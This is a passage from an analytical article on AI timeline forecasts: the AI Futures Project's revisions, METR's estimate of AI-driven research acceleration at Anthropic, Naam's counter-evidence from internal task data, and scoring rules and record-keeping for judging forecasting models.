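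| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | No April figure | January 2029 | The same | First listed forecast |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Data |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Halstead and co-authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | Later than Kokotajlo's | 2027 | The same | Data |

In November, Kokotajlo moved his date for the harder milestone forward by about a year or more. The change looks smaller if one compares only the years, because his August median, which was already in 2027, was for the Automated Coder, the easier milestone.

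### The December revision and how the press read it

*AI 2027* depicts an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast AI self-improvement, in 2027. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explained the choice of year in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, but 2027 was still his mode, the single most likely year. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast.

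The mode of such a forecast, its most likely date, is usually earlier than the median, because the possibility that the milestone takes decades pushes the median later. Many readers missed this distinction in December 2025. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the new model as "backpedaling" from a prediction that autonomous coding would probably arrive by 2027. The group published a clarification in January 2026. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of it, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had all compared old modes with new medians, which made the change look larger than it was. The group also changed the default settings on the model's website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's, which gave earlier dates.

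The size of the December revision depends on the measure used. With the settings at their median values, the old model gave 2027 to 2028 and the new one gave 2032. Lifland's simulated median moved by only about two years, from December 2028 to late 2030. His own forecast, which adjusted for what the model left out, moved by about two and a half years. AI Futures Project put the change at three to five years. Most of that change came from better modelling, so the revision mainly corrected the group's own mistake and was little evidence of whether AI progress had slowed.

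### April 2026: a mixture of reasons

By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates for the Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists four main reasons, and they belong to different kinds of revision:

- The switch to METR's enlarged task suite changed the measurement and made the trend steeper without any new progress.
- Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were new data.
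- A shorter doubling time for the time horizon was a changed parameter. The earlier median was 5.5 months, and Kokotajlo cut it to 4 and Lifland to 4.5.
- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This was also a changed parameter.

A simple exponential shows roughly how much each of the two parameters matters. Suppose the 80% horizon was one hour at the start of 2026 and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years then takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Cutting the doubling time to four months reduces this to 50 months, and also cutting the required horizon to one year reduces it to 44. The shorter doubling time therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the reduction. The group's simulation gives different dates because growth in it can speed up or slow down.

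These reasons also overlap. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened the doubling time partly because of the new task suite and partly because the new models continued the fast trend, both of which are already listed as separate reasons. The rest of the reduction came from further analysis of older data. The published list doesn't show how much of the year and a half came from news about AI, as a log of the forecast after each step would have.

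The lower requirement is the least convincing of the four. Kokotajlo explained it by the "impressiveness" of Opus 4.6, but the data already included that model's measured horizon. If he was impressed only by its ability on long tasks, he counted the same evidence twice, but he had a good reason to lower the requirement if the model was more useful than he had expected from its horizon.

### August 2026: new anchors, similar dates

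In August the group changed the structure of its forecast by adding the uplift and revenue anchors. Kokotajlo's median moved by about seven months and Lifland's by about five, though such a change might have moved the dates much further.

The uncertainty around those medians was much larger. Lifland and colleagues gave 80% intervals of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2027 to January 2050 for Halstead, and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. They stated that the forecasts assumed development would go as fast as was technically feasible.

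Lifland's median was back at 2030, where it had been in April 2025. In between, a better model had moved it later, and faster progress and new estimates had moved it earlier.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed employees and saw data on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of acceleration. On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

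The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The METR chart reproduced in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows growth rising from about 15 points a year to about 29.

Other choices of method change the result more than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when it included models from other companies. The estimate depends as much on the earlier growth rate as on the recent one. If Anthropic's normal rate had been a hypothetical 20 points a year instead of 15, a rise to 29 would be a speed-up of only 1.45. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may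 have been unusually low and that AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also gives reasons why its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The rest of the reasoning, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted. METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration came from AI, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The guess applies only to October 2026.

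Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. An earlier METR survey also gives reason for caution, since participants reported a median 3-fold gain in speed from AI tools but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work (METR, 2026).

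Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking the most important steps. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

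METR has some independence from the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. METR's judgement is therefore more credible than a company's claim about itself, but the 80% is still an expert guess based on evidence that almost nobody else has seen.

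### How a speed-up became a date

Five days later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors published a new forecast, based on their estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and adding 80% of that to 1 gives 1.72. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6.

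They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's research judgement keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's published shares of automated research tasks keep rising | Late 2027 |
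| Uplift per index point | Each further point on the capability index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027, depending on how much automation there was a year earlier |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI research becomes self-accelerating through software alone | 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The last method is a form of Bayesian updating. The group took the simulations from its existing model, discarded those that didn't match METR's estimate, and looked at the dates in the rest. In most of the remaining runs, AI had reached a high level of research taste by September 2026 and then sped up progress further. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later because the increase from May to November was slower than in most of the other remaining runs.

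The February date deserves less weight than it might seem to. A speed-up that large was very unlikely even under Kokotajlo's August settings, so the filter kept only unusual runs. Such an unlikely result may mean that the world is on one of the model's fast paths or that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

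The other methods are not independent of one another, because several depend on Anthropic's figures. The labour estimate also uses the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. Most of the methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late. But if Anthropic's recent progress was partly a temporary catch-up, their dates would be too early.

The authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". On the same assumption, they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The assumption matters because the authors call for a pause in the same post. If developers agree to one, the absence of a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2027 won't show that the authors were wrong.

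### Naam's argument from real tasks

Ramez Naam interprets the evidence very differently. In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly data for January to July on how often AI completed research tasks of different lengths inside the company. Google DeepMind followed with a similar chart for a single period, and in November OpenAI published a longer series using a revised method.

Naam uses these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to derive 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already higher than the one the company reported, because Naam allowed for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for errors in the AI's tools. Estimates derived from the Epoch index and METR's time horizons are 33 times as long as Naam's OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as his Google figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high on the same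 comparison.

Part of this gap was predictable, because the people METR times are not specialists in each task, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. The rest may arise because research inside a company often lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of benchmark tasks.

The 33-fold gap matters less than the growth rate, because at a doubling time of four months it is only about five doublings, or 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, and that the gap is therefore widening. If that continues, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive many years later than forecast.

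Four months of data from one company are weak support for such a claim. Researchers may also have given the AI harder work as it improved, which could keep its success rate on tasks of a given length flat even though the AI got better. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show growth.

### Whether the two sets of evidence conflict

METR's estimate and Naam's calculation measure different things:

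| | METR | Naam |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google |
| Quantity | Speed at which benchmark scores rise | Length of task AI completes 80% of the time |
| Tasks | Well specified and easy to check | Research work inside the companies |
| Main weakness | Most important evidence redacted | Short series, company data, adjusted by Naam |

Both could be right, because an assistant can save a researcher a lot of time even if it often fails on tasks longer than 15 minutes, as long as the researcher notices the failures quickly. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous work still contributes less.

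The two are harder to reconcile given how much faster the researchers would have to work. Cotra reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, researchers must then work about four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). Ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers would currently have to work ten times as fast. That would be surprising at a company whose AI was reliable only on 16-minute tasks. Either Anthropic's internal models are much better than those in Naam's data, AI is useful in ways that task length doesn't capture, or METR's estimate of AI's share is too high.

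The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The analysis is a reason to doubt the 80%, though it doesn't directly contradict METR, which confidently ruled out only training compute as the cause.

The sharpest conflict is between Naam's data and the forecast for 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without human researchers, so success on short tasks is not enough. If it needs an 80% horizon of one working week on real tasks, getting there from 16 minutes takes about 7.2 doublings. Each doubling would have to take less than two months to reach that horizon by the end of 2027, while four months per doubling would put the date in spring 2029. Nobody knows whether a week is the right requirement, and fast agents that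 check one another's work might manage with less. But reaching the milestone in 2027 would require either very rapid growth in this series or a sudden break from it.

Models did worse on the tasks in METR's November suite that needed judgement, which supports Naam's concern about messy tasks. Other replies concern the redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra has also asked for much more concrete evidence.

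On 18 November, the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the new forecast but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The writer worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than merely possible.

### Responsiveness or overreaction

A forecast can move later and then earlier again without being a bad one. The December change corrected a faulty model, while the April change came largely from faster measured progress, so the second did not simply undo the first. Lifland's median moved by about two years each time, within an 80% interval more than forty years wide. The test for excessive movement can't show whether these revisions were excessive, because it needs far more forecasts than this group has published.

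The November revision is harder to judge because it was large and mostly came from one source. A straight line between the 10th percentile and the median of Lifland's August forecast gives roughly an 18% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027. His chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by then must have been lower. To go from 18% to more than 50%, he needed evidence at least four and a half times as likely if the milestone arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't. A real 1.7-fold speed-up from AI could easily be that strong, since the August model rarely produced such a speed-up outside its fastest runs, but a 1.2-fold speed-up, at the low end of METR's range, would be too weak.

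The group also had some of this evidence earlier. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report, and at about 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. A forecaster who had revised in September would have had less to change in November. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, so the group could not have known its full extent when it published its August forecast.

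On balance, the November change was in the right direction, but "likely" in 2027 was probably too confident. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster gave the milestone a 20% chance in August and would give it 60% if METR's estimate were certain to be correct. If there is a 30% chance that the estimate is too unreliable to use, the new probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. Doubts about a single redacted report can therefore bring a forecast back below even odds, although a rise from 20% to 48% would still be a large revision.

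## Scoring the model and keeping its record

A model whose main claims are about 2040 cannot be scored for fourteen years unless the modeller also makes forecasts that can be checked sooner. These interim forecasts should follow from the same assumptions as the claims about 2040, so that a bad score is evidence against those assumptions. In the illustrative model, each interim forecast is an average over the three branches, weighted by their starting probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%. All the numbers are invented.

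| Due after | Event | Slowdown | Trend | Feedback | Model's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Capital spending by the five largest spenders is more than 60% above a year earlier | 5% | 20% | 50% | 23% |
| 12 months | The Epoch index has gained 20 points or more | 5% | 25% | 60% | 28% |
| 18 months | A new reasoning benchmark has saturated | 70% | 85% | 95% | 83% |
| 3 years | The Epoch index has gained 45 points or more | 1% | 40% | 95% | 42% |

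The benchmark forecast mostly tests an assumption that all three branches share, while the other three forecasts also test the branch probabilities. None of the four tests the model's predictions for the years after 2030. If growth in compute slows sharply in 2032, a model without that slowdown could still have had an excellent record in 2029.

### Three scoring rules

The most common rule for yes-or-no events is the Brier score:

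Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the first two events in the table don't happen and the last two do. The scores are 0.05, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.34, an average of 0.12. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Because the rule squares the difference between the forecast f and the outcome x, forecasters get their best expected score by publishing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but publishes f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p. Believing 70% and publishing 90% to sound decisive adds 0.04 to the expected score. If the rule used the absolute difference instead, the same forecaster would do best by publishing 100%.

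The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The same four forecasts score 0.26, 0.33, 0.19 and 0.87, an average of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for always answering 50%. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
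| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier score gives almost the same penalty whether a forecaster assigned the actual outcome a probability of 1% or 0.1%. The logarithmic score gives the 0.1% forecast a penalty 2.3 higher, and a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score therefore suits a model in which rare events matter a great deal. It is also convenient for revising the model, because the difference between two models' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them.

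For a quantity such as the index's gain over a year, the continuous ranked probability score covers the whole distribution:

score = average distance from the outcome − ½ × average distance between two random draws from the forecast

Suppose a forecaster considers gains of 10, 14 and 18 points equally likely, and the actual gain is 20. The three forecast gains are on average 6 points from the outcome, and two random draws from the forecast differ by 3.6 points on average. The score is the first figure minus half the second, or 6 − 1.8 = 4.2 points. The table compares this forecast with a narrower and a wider one.

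| Values given equal probability | Score if the gain is 14 | Score if the gain is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 0 | 6 |
| 10, 14, 18 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 5, 14, 23 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

This score penalises a forecast more the further it falls from the outcome. It also penalises a range that is wider than it needed to be.

An average score means little without a comparison. A modeller could add ten 99% forecasts of near-certain events to the four above and, once they came true, lower the average Brier score from 0.12 to 0.04 without knowing anything more about AI. To correct for this, the modeller can score a simple baseline forecast, such as "nothing changes" or "the recent trend continues", on the same questions.

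The other difficulty is small samples. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will score better on average than one who always says 60%, but needs about 230 independent questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A few dozen interim forecasts can show that a model is badly wrong, but they are too few to rank two good models reliably.

### How recent AI forecasts have done

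In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts on 172 questions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions with known outcomes. The institute ran the tournament and graded the forecasts, but other people made them.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. On that question, superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and a logarithmic score of 3.8, and experts get 0.84 and 2.5.

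The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Individuals in both groups were less accurate than the "no change" rule and simple trend extrapolation, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than trend extrapolation.

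People closer to the AI field did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
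| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's organisers recruited most participants through a newsletter and social media, and half of those who answered expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The organisers chose questions to track the view of the future behind *AI 2027*, so about half the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. The revenue miss is the most striking result. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

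In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had done better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd, who is on the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, also graded his own forecasts. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He counts three of five formal forecasts as within his intervals and two as much too slow, although several don't resolve until the end of 2026.

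The panel's median expert underestimated progress even more on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecast was a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

Todd's ranking of the groups is less well supported than these individual misses. Company leaders didn't answer the same questions as the panel, and nobody decided in advance which of their statements would count. Todd's own rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, up to three times as long. Most of the large misses also concern mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output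 so far.

### The grades for AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead compares how far each measure had moved by the end of 2025 with how far the scenario predicted it would move. Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, did the grading. A pace of 1 means that the measure moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast.

They put the overall pace at about 65%. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned compute, so they averaged within each category first to keep compute from dominating, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Without that step, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Their reason for preferring the lower figures is sound, but choosing an averaging rule after the results are in can move a grade by 20 points, so a modeller should fix the rule beforehand.

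Results on individual measures varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on its published graph, which contained an error. Most qualitative predictions were on pace, although the graders admit that some had been easy.

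The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, which starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, and the transition runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. In the group's simulation, which allows for slower growth in compute and staff, the transition falls between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Later grades were higher. In October 2026 Todd, citing the group's August update, put the pace at 70% to 90%. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The same measure had been behind pace in February, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In replies to readers, AI Futures Project accepted that this arguably made the February grade too harsh. Grades on this measure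 are unreliable in either direction because nobody can pin down its starting value.

### Does short-term accuracy predict long-term accuracy?

We can't answer this from the 2022 tournament yet. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100. So accurate forecasters disagree about those risks, and nobody knows which of them is right. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

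The best direct evidence comes from world politics. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance of border changes over the same periods. The table gives average Brier scores.

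| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Forecasts over 25 years were worse than those over five, but still had some value. The nuclear specialists were slightly ahead at five years and further ahead at 25. They had given the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years an average probability of 72% of doing so, compared with 9% for those that didn't. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over any period. The one group with an early lead kept it, which is some support for judging long forecasts by short ones.

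This is thin support, because only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose quantities that seldom change, and they acknowledge that they posed easy questions in a calm period. AI capability changes quickly, and "no change" would have been a terrible forecast for it every year since 2019. The study is more relevant to the slower-changing parts of a model to 2040, such as how many countries have a leading AI developer.

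It also shows how scores can mislead when events are rare. The nuclear specialists gave a nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, and the others gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out, they would have scored worse, with a logarithmic score of 3.21 against 2.63 for the others. In the same way, a modeller who gives little weight to the feedback branch, or to a war that stops chip exports, will score well every year until one of them happens.

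A bad short-term record should therefore count heavily against a model of AI, because the assumptions that failed usually support its later claims too. A good record should count for less, and only in favour of the parts of the model that it tested. Accurate forecasts of spending on chips, for example, are weak evidence that the model is right about whether AI will develop research judgement.

### Testing on the past

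A new model has no track record, but its author can fit it to data up to the end of 2022, use it to predict 2026, and compare its accuracy with that of a simple trend extrapolation.

Such a test can show how far a forecast misses when the growth rate changes. Growth in the Epoch index, for example, rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. A straight line at the older rate would have predicted a rise of 30 points from the end of 2022 to September 2026, but growth at the two rates adds up to about 47. The forecast would have been about 17 points too low, which is more than a year of progress at the newer rate. A model that allowed for a change in the growth rate would have had a wider range and probably a better score.

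The test is still unfair. The 8-point estimate uses data from after 2022, the index didn't exist then, and Epoch AI calculated the early scores partly from benchmarks that came later. The modeller also knows how those years turned out, as in any comparison on past data. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses from the forecasting site Metaculus, such leaks of later information make tests on resolved questions error-prone.

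A modeller can make a test on past data more reliable by using only data published by the cut-off date, repeating the test with cut-offs in 2023 and 2024, and reporting every version tried instead of only the best one. Such a test is useful for rejecting models. If a model can't reproduce 2026 from 2022, even within a wide range, there is no reason to believe its forecasts for 2040. Even with these precautions, forecasts that people recorded at the time, such as those from the 2022 tournament, are much stronger evidence than a test on past data.

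### The record

Nobody can score a forecast that its author has quietly rewritten. Each published version of a model therefore needs a date and a frozen copy, and each change needs an entry in a log. The log of the illustrative model might look like this, with invented dates:

| Version | Date | Slowdown / trend / feedback | Kind of change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | January 2027 | 30% / 45% / 25% | First version | |
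| 1.1 | January 2028 | 5% / 41% / 54% | New data | The Epoch index gained 20 points |
| 1.2 | March 2028 | 39% / 47% / 14% | Corrected measurement | Epoch AI changed the gain to 17 points |

Version 1.1 looks embarrassing by March, but it has to stay in the record because a reader in 2035 may want to know how often the modeller reacted to a measurement that didn't hold up.

The AI Futures Project gives each forecast its own dated page. When Lifland and colleagues reported in November 2026 that their model had been wrong, they could link to Kokotajlo's settings as they stood on 16 August. The group also kept both versions of its faulty time-horizon graph visible. If it had replaced the graph without comment, only the flattering grade of 1.04 would have remained.

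A model's record should report misses as fully as hits. The State of AI Report, an annual review, lists 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 and grades them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report grades itself, but anyone can check the verdicts. Its hit rate of 48% is hard to interpret without probabilities, since that rate would be excellent if the forecast events were unlikely and poor if they were almost certain. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outsider's assessment of the 2024 essay of the same name, usefully states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

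Some questions will never resolve. For example, the 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI then dropped the category. Open Philanthropy notes that long-range forecasts are especially likely to have this problem, because a data series that an agency measures reliably today may no longer exist when the forecast is due. The record should list such questions as unscored and give the reason, so that nobody can drop an awkward forecast by calling it unclear.

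Where possible, the modeller should save the data and code with each version. A link to a live database is not enough, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores and METR replaces old tasks. If the model is written in words, the modeller can save the text and the list of sources.

### Ten questions for someone else's model

A model that fails either of the first two questions can't be scored. Poor answers to the others are reasons to widen its range or to trust only part of it.

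1. Could two people who disagree about AI agree on whether the main event had happened by the stated date?
2. Does every branch have a probability, do the probabilities add up to 1, and are conditions such as "no deliberate slowdown" in plain view?
3. Who measured the starting data, and how far would the answer for 2040 move if those measurements were off by their usual error?
4. What has to remain true for each trend to continue, and when might it stop being true?
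5. How strongly does AI speed up AI research in the model, and what happens at other plausible values?
6. How much probability is left for wars, crashes and political decisions, and for the chance that the whole approach is wrong?
7. Which observation within the next two years would lower the main probability, and by roughly how much?
8. Have any of the forecasts fallen due, and did they beat a simple trend on the same questions?
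9. Who chose those questions, who graded them, and did either gain from a good result?
10. Can a reader find every earlier version, with the reason for each change and the misses still in place?
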